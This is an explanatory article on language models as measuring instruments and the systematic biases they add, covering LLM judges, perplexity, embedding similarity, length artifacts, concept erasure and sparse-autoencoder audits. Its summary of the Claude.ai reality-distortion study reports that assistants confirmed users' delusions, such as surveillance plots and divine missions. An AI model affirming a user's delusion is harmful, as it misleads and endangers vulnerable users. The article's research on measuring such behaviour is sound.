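# Language models as measuring instruments for text and data, and the bias they add

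## How a language model measures text, and where its bias comes in

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Researchers and companies use these models as measuring instruments to grade answers, score web pages for inclusion in training sets, and turn documents into vectors (lists of numbers) that software can compare and cluster. A model used this way can err consistently in one direction, and that direction depends partly on what the model learned in training. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long had terms and methods for such errors in physical instruments, and most of them also apply to text.

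*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to estimate how often an assistant's replies could distort a user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations and kept 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then used a written rubric to rate each of these on a four-step scale from none to severe. It rated 0.076% of the whole sample, about 1,140 conversations, severe for "reality distortion potential". Because the sample is so large, the 95% interval extends less than 0.005 percentage points to either side.

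The check against human judgment was far smaller. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one step in 96%. The conversations came from users who had left feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. This sample is reasonable for testing whether the model recognises severe cases, but it gives very little idea of how often the model rates an ordinary conversation as severe, which matters most when severe cases are this rare.

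### Three kinds of reading

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. From the last layer's activations, it computes a probability for every possible next token. An analyst can use the text the model writes, the probabilities it assigns, or its activations as the instrument's reading.

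The severity ratings above are written verdicts from an LLM judge, a model prompted to grade or compare texts. The analyst puts the rubric and the text into the prompt, the model produces an answer token by token, and a script searches that answer for a number or a word such as "severe". The instrument consists of the model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings and the code that parses the output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of autonomous AI agents, published its prompts word for word and used dated model versions. It also checked both of its model-based steps against hand coding, and one failed.

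Bias can enter a language model's verdict at pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and again at preference tuning, when developers adjust it towards answers that people preferred. Many developers tune with a reward model, a language model that returns a single score for an answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores depend on the pretrained model underneath as well as on the preference data. The paper compared ten public reward models, some built on Llama models and some on Gemma models, by asking questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and ranking the scores for possible answers. Llama-based models favoured words of individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and Gemma-based models favoured words of attachment ("love", "friends"). The researchers then trained their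 own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings, and found the same difference. It originated in pretraining, because the two pretrained models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words. The experiment tested only one-word answers, so it leaves open how much this bias would change the grade of an ordinary essay.

Those probabilities are readings in their own right. The usual summary is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

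perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means that the text resembles what the model learned from, so the pretraining text is an unstated standard. A well-written page in a dialect that was scarce in that text can have higher perplexity than a block of boilerplate. Later tuning shifts the probabilities again. Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to the model, so using it as a stand-in for quality assumes that familiarity and quality are correlated.

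The third kind of reading uses the activations. Software condenses the activations for a whole text into one vector, called an embedding, often by averaging over the tokens. It then compares texts by the distance or angle between their vectors. *Who's in Charge?* also used embeddings to cluster descriptions of the behaviour its judge had flagged. Most embedding models go through contrastive tuning, in which developers supply pairs of texts that count as matching, and training moves the vectors in each pair closer together and the vectors of other texts away. The choice of pairs determines what counts as similar. If the matching pairs mostly share a topic, two texts on the same topic will have similar vectors even when they contradict each other.

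A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. It learns the weights from examples labelled by people or another model. The weights can also pick up anything that correlates with the label in those examples. If most of the toxic examples are short, the probe may partly measure shortness. A sparse autoencoder is a network that trains without labels. It rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. People or models name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Bias can enter through the autoencoder's training text and through the naming, since a feature named "anger" may respond to exclamation marks.

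Researchers can also use activations to inspect a judge. Most research on judge bias changes the input and observes the output. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) instead looks for a direction in the judge's activations along which its bias concentrates, and manipulates that direction to test whether it causes the bias. None of these methods has a settled practice yet. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the AI centre at NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Steed and Bergman list both LLM judges and hidden activations among the instruments whose proper uses and limits are still unclear.

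### The vocabulary of measurement

The standard international vocabulary of metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" and gives a steel rod as an example. The measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, but the rod is at 23 °C when it is measured. Steel expands by roughly 12 millionths per degree, so a one-metre rod is then about 35 micrometres too long. Ten measurements of the rod will give slightly different readings. This scatter is random error, which varies unpredictably and can be reduced by averaging. All ten readings also include the same extra 35 micrometres. This is systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains that repetition cannot reduce systematic error, but calibration can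 often detect it and allow a correction.

Temperature here is a nuisance property, or "influence quantity" in metrology. It affects the reading but is not the quantity being measured, which is called the measurand. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, writes the signal as S = P(m; q₁, …, q_N), where m is the measurand and the q's are the influence quantities. Recovering m from S requires knowing the q's and how each one affects the signal. For the rod, a thermometer and one coefficient are enough. For a toxicity score, the q's may include length, dialect, topic and formatting, and nobody has a complete list.

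The measurand itself can be vague. "Toxic", for example, is a much looser specification than "length at 20 °C". JCGM calls the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty, and no instrument can reduce the total uncertainty below it. Keller and colleagues complain that many evaluations of AI systems lack a precise definition of what they measured, which also leaves open their construct validity, or whether they capture the concept they are named for. A transcript does not show what a user truly values or comes to believe, so *Who's in Charge?* measures the potential for distortion and treats actual distortion separately.

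Labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic" are also hard to treat as measurements, because they are categories without magnitude. JCGM calls this kind of property nominal and excludes it from measurement. The share of toxic documents in a corpus is a quantity, because one gets it by counting. Scores from 1 to 5 fall between the two. They have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, so an average to two decimals is more precise than the scale supports. For categories, *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a probability to each possible class. It also names five sources of uncertainty in a classifier, including labelling errors in its training data.

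Uncertainty, in the technical sense, is the spread of values that the measured quantity could have, given everything that is known. It includes doubt about systematic effects, so an interval that reflects only the sample size, like the one around the 0.076%, covers just one component of the uncertainty, possibly the smallest.

Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to reference values, then uses that relation to turn a reading into a result. The reference must also be calibrated, and so on back to an agreed starting point. This unbroken series of documented calibrations is called a traceability chain, and each link adds uncertainty. At Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the chain for electrical resistance starts from a quantum effect that yields about 12,900 ohms, and technicians work up from there to larger resistors by factors of ten or a hundred.

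Even a good chain of calibrations can contain an undetected error. Giblin, Fletcher and Porter (2025), in *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL*, describe how the laboratory's calibrations of two large resistor values were off by about 0.7 parts per million from 2001 to 2015. For one of the two, the certificates stated an uncertainty of only 0.4 parts per million. The analysis software had mishandled a voltmeter signal, so the resistance of some connecting wires affected the result. Careful repetition over those fourteen years reproduced the error, and a comparison among 21 laboratories did not reveal it because the comparison could not resolve differences much below 4 parts per million. The error was discovered when the laboratory and its German counterpart measured a new, more stable instrument and got different results. The staff could recompute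 the old results because the raw data were still on file.

For text, the corresponding chain would link the judge model's measurement of a corpus to a smaller set of reference labels, usually human, and link those labels to a written definition of the property. Whether human labels are reliable enough for this role is a separate question.

### Two senses of calibration and two of bias

In machine learning, "calibration" has a different meaning. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model gives every document in a corpus a 20% chance of being toxic, and 20% of the documents are toxic. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst who counts only documents above 50% will count no toxic documents. Conversely, a scale that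 always shows two grams too much is useful once its owner knows to subtract them.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias of a language-model judge as a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on an identifiable group of texts. For example, a judge that favours answers from its own model family is overconfident about those answers. The method corrects the judge's confidence on many groups at once. Its guarantee covers groups whose error pattern shows up in the representation available to it, so bias from a nuisance property that the representation doesn't capture stays uncorrected.

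"Bias" also has two meanings. Most writing on AI measurement uses it for a systematic error, although JCGM strictly reserves the word for an estimate of that error. In everyday speech it means unfair treatment of a group of people. A judge that prefers long answers has a measurement bias that need not involve any social group. A model that correctly reports that an archive is full of racist language has no measurement bias. The two kinds of bias coincide when the nuisance property marks a group, as when a toxicity score rises with a minority's dialect. The mechanism is the same as with length, but the harm is different. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on 12 biases, including length, position and race, and found most judges highly susceptible to a wide range of them.

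### What more data does to a wrong reading

Two numbers describe the errors of an instrument that returns yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that it marks positive, and specificity is the share of true negatives that it marks negative. Take a corpus in which 20% of documents are toxic, and an instrument with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9. It flags nine tenths of the toxic documents and, wrongly, one tenth of the others:

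0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 26%

There are four times as many harmless documents as harmful ones, so false alarms outnumber missed documents and the two errors do not cancel. An analyst who does not know this will put the usual 95% interval around the reading. The intervals below assume that the reading equals its average of 26%.

| Documents | 95% interval | Contains the true 20%? |
|---|---|---|
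| 100 | 17.4% to 34.6% | yes |
| 1,000 | 23.3% to 28.7% | no |
| 10,000 | 25.1% to 26.9% | no |

With 100 documents, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true value. Once there are slightly more than 200, the interval excludes it, and adding more makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Asking the model the same question several times would not help either, because the six-point error comes from how this model responds to this kind of text.

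Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who run a daily measurement of this sort at Pinterest, give the general formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. If the true share is θ, the sensitivity is r and the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) is f, the expected measured share is rθ + f(1 − θ). The size and sign of the error therefore depend on θ. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as above, the measured share is too high when fewer than half the documents are toxic, correct at exactly half, and too low beyond that. Differences between corpora also shrink. If 10% of documents are toxic in one corpus and 20% in another, the measured shares are 18% and 26%, so a gap of ten points becomes eight. An analyst who knows r and f can work back from 26% to 20%, but usually needs a sample of human labels to estimate them.

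The values of r and f can also differ between texts. Suppose specificity falls to 0.8 for documents in one dialect. If 20% of the documents in a corpus in that dialect are toxic, as in the first corpus, the measured rate is 34%. This is eight points higher than the first corpus's measured rate, and the whole difference comes from the instrument.

Real models can be much further off than the example. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) had models classify single sentences as harmful or not. The models rarely missed a harmful sentence, with sensitivity often above 85 to 95%, but they often marked 60 to 70% of all sentences as harmful when only 10 to 40% were. Even if they marked 60% and 40% were harmful, they mislabeled at least a third of the harmless sentences. High sensitivity alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's count is right.

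Rare properties are even harder to measure. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the instrument wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the measured violations are then false. The 0.076% measured on Claude.ai is similarly low. Because false positives count towards that figure, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.076%, but it could be anywhere between zero and that level. *Who's in Charge?* argues that, for its related measure of actual distortion, a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections. This shows that the false-positive rate is low in absolute terms, which is not enough when the measured rate is just as low.

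Some of the severe cases are surely real. The study's summaries describe assistants confirming surveillance plots and divine missions, though a model wrote the summaries too. Reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations would show what share deserved the label, but under the study's privacy rules no person read the raw transcripts. The study can also miss cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small screening model threw out 11.7% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for any kind of distortion. These figures don't show whether wrongly flagged or missed cases are more common, and the narrow interval around 0.076% doesn't account for either error.

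To measure such errors, researchers need to know or estimate the true value, and the evidence about language models differs mainly in how they do this. In a simulation, as in the 20% example, researchers choose the true value, but they also choose how the simulated instrument fails. They can also plant a difference in real material and check whether the instrument finds it. Christian and colleagues trained a model to favour ten words about authority, then checked which of several scores recovered those words. A score that finds a planted difference may still miss subtler ones. Researchers can also keep the content fixed and change only its order or style. The true difference in quality is then zero, so any change in the measurement is error, even if nobody knows how good the text is. Often, though, researchers estimate the true value. Pinterest validates its model against the majority vote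 of three human labels, so the disagreements include both the model's errors and the labellers'.

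## Experiments that hold content fixed: what embedding similarity responds to

Embedding similarity suits experiments that hold content fixed, because software can re-embed an altered text with almost no effort and the similarity score comes from a formula short enough to analyze. Researchers use the measure to study whether people have written more alike since ChatGPT appeared, how varied a training set is, or which documents in an archive describe the same event. All of these uses assume that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and that little else affects the distance between them.

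### Averaging the similarity of every pair

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To measure how alike n texts are, an analyst scales each embedding x to length 1, computes the cosine for every pair, and takes the average, H:

H = Σ xᵢ · xⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

There is a shortcut that avoids going through the pairs. If s is the sum of all n vectors, then s · s contains every pair's product plus n products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1. Therefore

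H = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1)) ≈ |m|²

where m = s/n is the mean vector and n is large. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, point out the consequence: any component that all the embeddings share inflates H. Suppose that every vector has a common part with squared length 0.92, plus an individual part at right angles to the common part and to everyone else's individual part. H is then 0.92 even if the texts have nothing to do with each other, and similar content can add at most 0.08.

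That example is close to a real case. Random pairs of Reddit comments have an average cosine of 0.92 in embeddings from DeBERTa-v3, a language model that was not trained to compare texts.

### Why embeddings share a direction

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reported that the vectors in almost every layer of three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of almost 1.

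An early explanation of the cone concerns rare tokens. Each training step raises the model's score for the token that actually comes next and lowers its scores for all other tokens. A rare token is almost never the next one, so training keeps pushing its vector in much the same direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) identified part of this push as the key cause.

Rare tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found the same crowding in models that read characters or bytes, where rare words should matter much less, and in most of the speech and image models they tested. They trace it partly to self-attention, the step that sets how much each token draws on the others. As one BERT model trained, the vectors that self-attention compares drifted along a common axis, and attention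 became more concentrated on a few tokens. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, suggest that the crowding may reflect a simplification that helps models generalise, so a better language model is not necessarily better at measuring similarity.

Length comes in when software averages the token vectors into one vector for the text. As a rough model, let each token's vector have a common part with squared length 1 and an independent individual part, also with squared length 1. Averaging over N tokens leaves the common part alone and shrinks the individual part's squared length to 1/N. Two unrelated texts of N tokens then have a cosine of about

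1 / (1 + 1/N)

which is 0.91 for ten tokens and 0.99 for 150. Tokens in a real text are not independent, so the real increase is slower.

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) documented this clustering of longer texts and attributed it to the attention mechanism. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) attributed it more to what longer texts contain. They lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating each sentence up to ten times or by joining it to other sentences picked at random. Repetition reduced the average distance between embeddings only mildly, while joining ten different sentences reduced it about three times as much. Most of what analysts call a length effect may therefore come from averaging over more varied material.

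### A political finding that followed comment length

In August 2026 Fengming Liu, of the University of Chicago, posted a study of 6,056,593 comments written between 2019 and 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Using H with DeBERTa embeddings, Liu found that conservative users' comments in the first forum had been growing more diverse until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, after which H rose 0.0081 above the earlier trend. Progressive users' comments in the other forum showed no such change. The difference between the groups appeared in several statistical designs, including regression discontinuity and matching, but all of them relied on the same kind of embedding measurement.

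By November, Liu (2026) had withdrawn the claim and replaced the original paper with a reanalysis, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*. The conservatives' comments had shortened from an average of about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, and then stopped getting shorter. Since shorter comments have a lower H under DeBERTa, H also fell and then levelled off. The statistical model fitted a straight line to the years when H was falling and extended it past December 2022, so the gap between this line and the flat series appeared as a break.

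Liu and co-author Mingyu Shu tested that explanation in several ways. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and embedded only the first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words of each, so the authors and topics were the same at every length. They compared DeBERTa with two encoders (embedding models) tuned for sentence similarity.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random comments | H at 10 words | H at 150 words |
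|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151 | nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151 |

The increase of 0.064 under DeBERTa is eight times the reported break. BGE's increase is larger, so tuning a model for similarity does not by itself prevent length from affecting the result. Some of the increase may come from content, since a ten-word opening lacks much of what the full comment says, and the experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that the added sentences do contribute. This affects why the increase occurs more than whether it matters. If people start writing shorter comments, H falls under DeBERTa whether or not their views have changed.

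Truncation shows that length can change H, but not that it did in this dataset. To test that, Liu and Shu built a placebo by replacing each comment in a sample of 915,225 with a random comment of about the same length from any group and month. This kept the comment lengths in each group and month roughly the same but removed the original topics, authors, dates and politics. The placebo series correlated with the real conservative series at 0.97. The conservative break exceeded the progressive one by 0.0089 in the sample and by an average of 0.0072 over fifty placebo draws, so length alone reproduced 81% of the asymmetry.

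The placebo comments were real, and short comments may cover different subjects from long ones. To rule this out, Liu and Shu simulated both forums from a single pool of 8,000 long comments. For each group and month, they drew comments and cut them to the observed lengths. Every simulated group had the same mix of content, yet the asymmetry was 0.0069, or 78% of the original. The simulation also showed that the significance test produces too many false positives. With no change in length, it found a "significant" break in 10 to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%.

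To correct for comment length, Liu divided the comments into five length bands, computed H within each, and averaged the five values with equal weight, so having more short comments no longer lowers a month's H. Using mpnet on all six million comments, Liu found a conservative break of 0.13 standard deviations of the earlier monthly series, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48. The original measure had given 0.96, which is well above that interval, so a break that large is unlikely.

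The corrected comparison between the two camps is much less informative. Its estimate is close to zero, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations or more. The results also depend on the starting year. If the series starts in 2021 instead of 2019, r/AskConservatives shows a break of 0.61 standard deviations for conservatives and 0.85 for progressives. Something may have changed in that forum, but there is no evidence in these data that the change was specific to conservatives.

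Another change remained after the check for comment length. In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average left-wing and right-wing comments fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A placebo that kept only the comments' lengths never produced a distance above 0.001. Liu does not explain the convergence, and treats it as a description of these forums.

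The same error can arise when texts get longer. Liu and Shu repeated the test on 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites. On two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa's H jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022, which could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. But answers had also grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, and the length placebo jumped more than the real series, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations.

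The size of the effect depends on both the encoder and the texts. BGE's H rose steeply with length on Reddit but was nearly flat on Stack Exchange. An analyst therefore can't apply a correction factor from one corpus to another. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure how alike texts are, and rated ten as having at least medium exposure to this error. Those ratings are their own judgment and don't show that the ten results are wrong. Of the twelve studies that followed texts over time, none that they could verify had adjusted the similarity for length. Length is also a familiar problem for LLM judges and quality classifiers, though the mechanisms differ.

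### A correction that reversed a real effect

Centring, the usual correction for a shared component that may inflate H, does not remove the effect of text length. It subtracts the corpus mean from every embedding and then rescales each result to length 1. After centring, DeBERTa's H for the truncated comments fell from 0.337 at ten words to 0.026 at forty, then rose to 0.321 at 150. The shortest and longest comments form separate clusters, both far from the mean.

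Rescaling can do worse damage by erasing the difference between a pair of similar stories and a pair that is much less alike. Two stories that each lie 0.1 from the mean, in perpendicular directions, are only 0.14 apart. Two others that each lie 0.5 from the mean, also in perpendicular directions, are 0.71 apart. After rescaling, both pairs are 1.41 apart with a cosine of 0.

Liu and Shu found this in data from a randomised experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. People wrote 293 short stories, some with ideas from an AI. With raw embeddings, stories by writers given one AI idea were more similar to each other than stories by unaided writers, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations depending on the encoder, which agrees with the published finding. After centring and rescaling, the effect became negative under all three encoders (−0.39 with BGE, for example). The AI-assisted stories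 lay closer to the overall mean, partly because stories from the AI conditions made up two thirds of the stories averaged. Centring therefore left them with short vectors, and rescaling those vectors amplified mostly noise.

A safer measure is the squared distance from each story to the average of the other stories in its group, without rescaling. Subtracting a common vector doesn't change these distances, and the measure recovered the original effect. DeBERTa is a poor encoder for this purpose, but its raw readings still gave the right sign, which Liu and Shu attribute to the strength of the experimental design. Despite random assignment, the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17% longer than the others. After controlling for length, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of conventional significance.

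### Removing source and language

Centring removes only what all the texts share. In a corpus that combines several sources or languages, texts from the same source or language also share features that the others lack. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and bill summaries by subject, but finds that many of the clusters contain mainly tweets or mainly bill summaries.

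Their analysis splits an embedding into parts. In simplified notation,

x = z + c + u + noise

where z comes from the content of interest, c from a known confounder such as source or language, and u from confounders that nobody has recorded. The similarity of two documents is then

x₀ · x₁ = z₀ · z₁ + c₀ · c₁ + u₀ · u₁ + cross terms

Only z₀ · z₁ measures similarity of content. The term c₀ · c₁ raises the similarity score of two German texts, so a German summary of one court case can be closer to a German summary of an unrelated case than to an Italian summary of the first case.

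To remove c, Fan and colleagues use linear concept erasure, specifically a method called LEACE that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Embed every document and record its source or language as a label.
2. Compute how the embeddings covary with the label. With two languages, this gives the direction from one language's average vector to the other's.
3. Transform the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, remove the label's direction there, and undo the transformation.
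4. Add a constant vector so that the overall mean stays where it was.

LEACE applies a linear map to the embeddings that gives the two languages the same average vector. No linear classifier can then predict the language from the embeddings better than by always guessing the more common one. Among the linear maps that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. A non-linear classifier might still recover some information about the language.

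The best test used summaries of leading Swiss court decisions, which exist in parallel German, French and Italian versions, so each document has a known correct match. Fan and colleagues pooled 1,024 German–Italian pairs with 1,760 unpaired summaries and measured how often a document's nearest neighbour was its counterpart (Recall@1). With E5-large, a multilingual encoder, Recall@1 rose from 0.18 to 0.83 after they erased language from the embeddings. The embeddings already contained the information needed to match the cases, but the language difference had obscured it.

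Erasure can't supply information an encoder never captured. MiniLM, a small encoder, went from 0.003 to only 0.023 on the same task. Erasure helped E5-large less on French and Italian, where its score was already 0.83 and rose to 0.98. Across the matching tasks, erasure helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings. In the German–French data, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

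Removing a direction could also remove useful information. Fan and colleagues fitted erasers on their own corpora and applied them to two encoders on standard retrieval and similarity benchmarks. Scores did not fall, which suggests that erasure does little general damage, but these benchmarks cannot detect a loss specific to one corpus. If senators tweet mostly about immigration while the bills are mostly about taxation, the difference between the average tweet and the average bill includes a difference in subject, which erasure also removes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort z when content and source are related. An analyst who wants to know whether two sources cover different subjects should not erase the source first.

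The unrecorded part, u, stays in the embeddings, and Fan and colleagues say it is unclear whether erasure reduces or increases the bias from u. The method also needs a label for every document and enough documents per label. Erasing the source did not help with a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a few. Fan and colleagues also note that another team had mixed results with the same method in multilingual search, where short queries must match long documents.

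### Names

Some nuisance properties, such as names, are in the text itself. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) made twenty versions of each summary in a set of film and book summaries, changing only the names of people and countries. Across 14 embedding models, the average cosine similarity between versions of the same summary ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. They argue that it should be close to 1. That is a little strict, since moving a plot from Belgium to France changes the story slightly, but the plots were otherwise identical.

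Manchanda and Shivaswamy give the example of a story in which Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In a paraphrase, Jelani does the same. In a third story, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of the 14 models placed the two Alejandro stories closer together than the two in which the bird is fed. One of the thirteen was all-mpnet-base-v2, whose results barely changed in the length experiment, so an encoder that passes a test for one nuisance property may still fail a test for another. Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggest having a language model delete the names before embedding, which makes sense for comparing plots but not for finding articles about a particular person.

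### Whether a corrected reading measures diversity

Fixed-content experiments measure error only for the nuisance properties varied and the encoders and texts tested. A measurement that stays constant when the content is fixed may also stay constant when the content changes, or it may change for a reason the analyst did not intend. To show that H measures homogenisation, researchers need to test it on cases where homogenisation varies.

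Liu and Shu ran a partial test of this kind on the Reddit data. They chose 30 US political events and used mpnet to measure the similarity between comments from different threads. Similarity rose in the week of an event and the week after, but the rise disappeared when they removed each week's dominant topic from the embeddings. People were writing about the same news, but there was no sign that they were writing about it in a more similar way. Whether this counts as homogenisation depends on how one defines the measurand, which no correction for length can settle.

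The choice of encoder affects what embedding similarity measures. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With an encoder trained to capture writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. An analyst who used only the first encoder would have missed this large difference in style.

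Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 formulas for measuring diversity. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 items, increasing one of the three in five steps while holding the others fixed, and checked whether each formula put the sets in the right order. Some sets contained artificial vectors, and others sentences from Wikipedia, categorized by article topic.

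Mean pairwise distance (1 − H) is the most common measure in the field, but several alternatives beat it on all three aspects. One reason may be that it barely changes when topics are added to an already varied set. If k topics are equally common and equally far apart, about 1 − 1/k of pairs come from different topics, so going from 10 topics to 50 raises that share only from 90% to 98%. The Vendi score, which uses the main directions of variation to estimate an effective number of distinct items, did better. Graph Entropy, which is based on how each item's distances to the others are distributed, did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences.

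Six measures met the benchmark's standard for accuracy and consistency on all three aspects with artificial vectors, but none did with real sentences. Part of the drop may come from noise in the reference labels, since about 18% of the sentences that one researcher checked did not support their assigned topic. The results also depended on the encoder. Mean pairwise distance tracked both variety and balance reasonably well with Qwen3, but neither well with MiniLM. With a version of E5, it tracked balance closely but not variety.

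## Tests on planted differences: auditing datasets with a model's internal features

Embedding distance can show that two sets of texts differ without showing how. An analyst who wants to know what sets one chatbot's answers apart, or whether a training set contains some odd regularity, needs labeled measurements. A sparse autoencoder supplies tens of thousands of them. Researchers test this kind of audit mainly by planting known differences in the data and checking whether the audit finds them.

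### How a reader model compares two datasets

The model that reads the documents need not be the one that wrote them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B as a "reader" for film descriptions, web comments and the answers of other chatbots. Their method has five steps:

1. Pass a document through the reader and record the activations x for each token at layer 50.
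2. Convert each x into feature values, a = σ(Wx + b). W and b come from the trained autoencoder, and σ sets most values to zero. The list a has 65,536 entries, one per feature.
3. For each feature, keep the highest value over all the document's tokens.
4. Record whether the feature responded anywhere in the document.
5. Compute the share of documents in which each feature responded, subtract one dataset's share from the other's, and rank the features by the difference.

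A language model has already labelled each feature, based on ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. The analyst reads the labels of the top-ranked features.

Taking the maximum preserves a property that appears in only one sentence, which an average would dilute. But it also makes the result depend on document length. If a feature responds by accident to one token in a thousand, it will respond at least once in about 10% of 100-token documents and 39% of 500-token documents. A dataset of longer documents can therefore seem to have more of almost every property.

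### Known differences and planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on datasets whose differences they knew. One test compared film descriptions from a single genre with descriptions from other genres, and another compared ordinary chatbot answers with answers in a particular tone. GPT-5 scored the labels of the top five features against the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. As a simple baseline, GPT-5 read both datasets and described the main difference in a sentence. This scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones, so these tests give no reason to prefer features over the baseline.

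Some of the points may have been lost because the reference names were imprecise. For the tone called "organized", the top feature's label was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which earned only half a point. But the prompt that produced this tone had told the model to write its answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label arguably described the planted difference better than "organized" did.

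A harder test concerned correlations. The researchers mixed ten planted texts into 990 documents from the Pile, a public training corpus. The planted texts combined properties that rarely go together, such as Croatian with many emojis, or the rules of baseball with slang. For every pair of features i and j, the method computes the normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[ p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i,j)

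Here p(i) is the share of documents in which feature i responds, and p(i,j) is the share in which features i and j both respond. If Croatian and emojis appear only in the ten planted texts out of 1,000 documents, all three shares are 0.01 and the score is 1, the maximum. If emojis appear in 200 documents instead, the score falls to 0.35. The method thus favours pairs in which both properties are rare. It also discards pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because their correlation is expected.

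The feature method recovered the planted pairs. An LLM that read the same documents and listed correlations found them only sometimes, and its list changed when the researchers shuffled the documents, even with random sampling switched off. In a larger test with 1% planted texts, the LLM found the baseball pair in all ten batches of 1,000 documents but the Croatian pair in only one. But the researchers had an advantage, because they recognised a recovered pair by keywords such as "Slavic" and "emoji". An analyst who did not know what to expect would have to notice the pair in a list of others.

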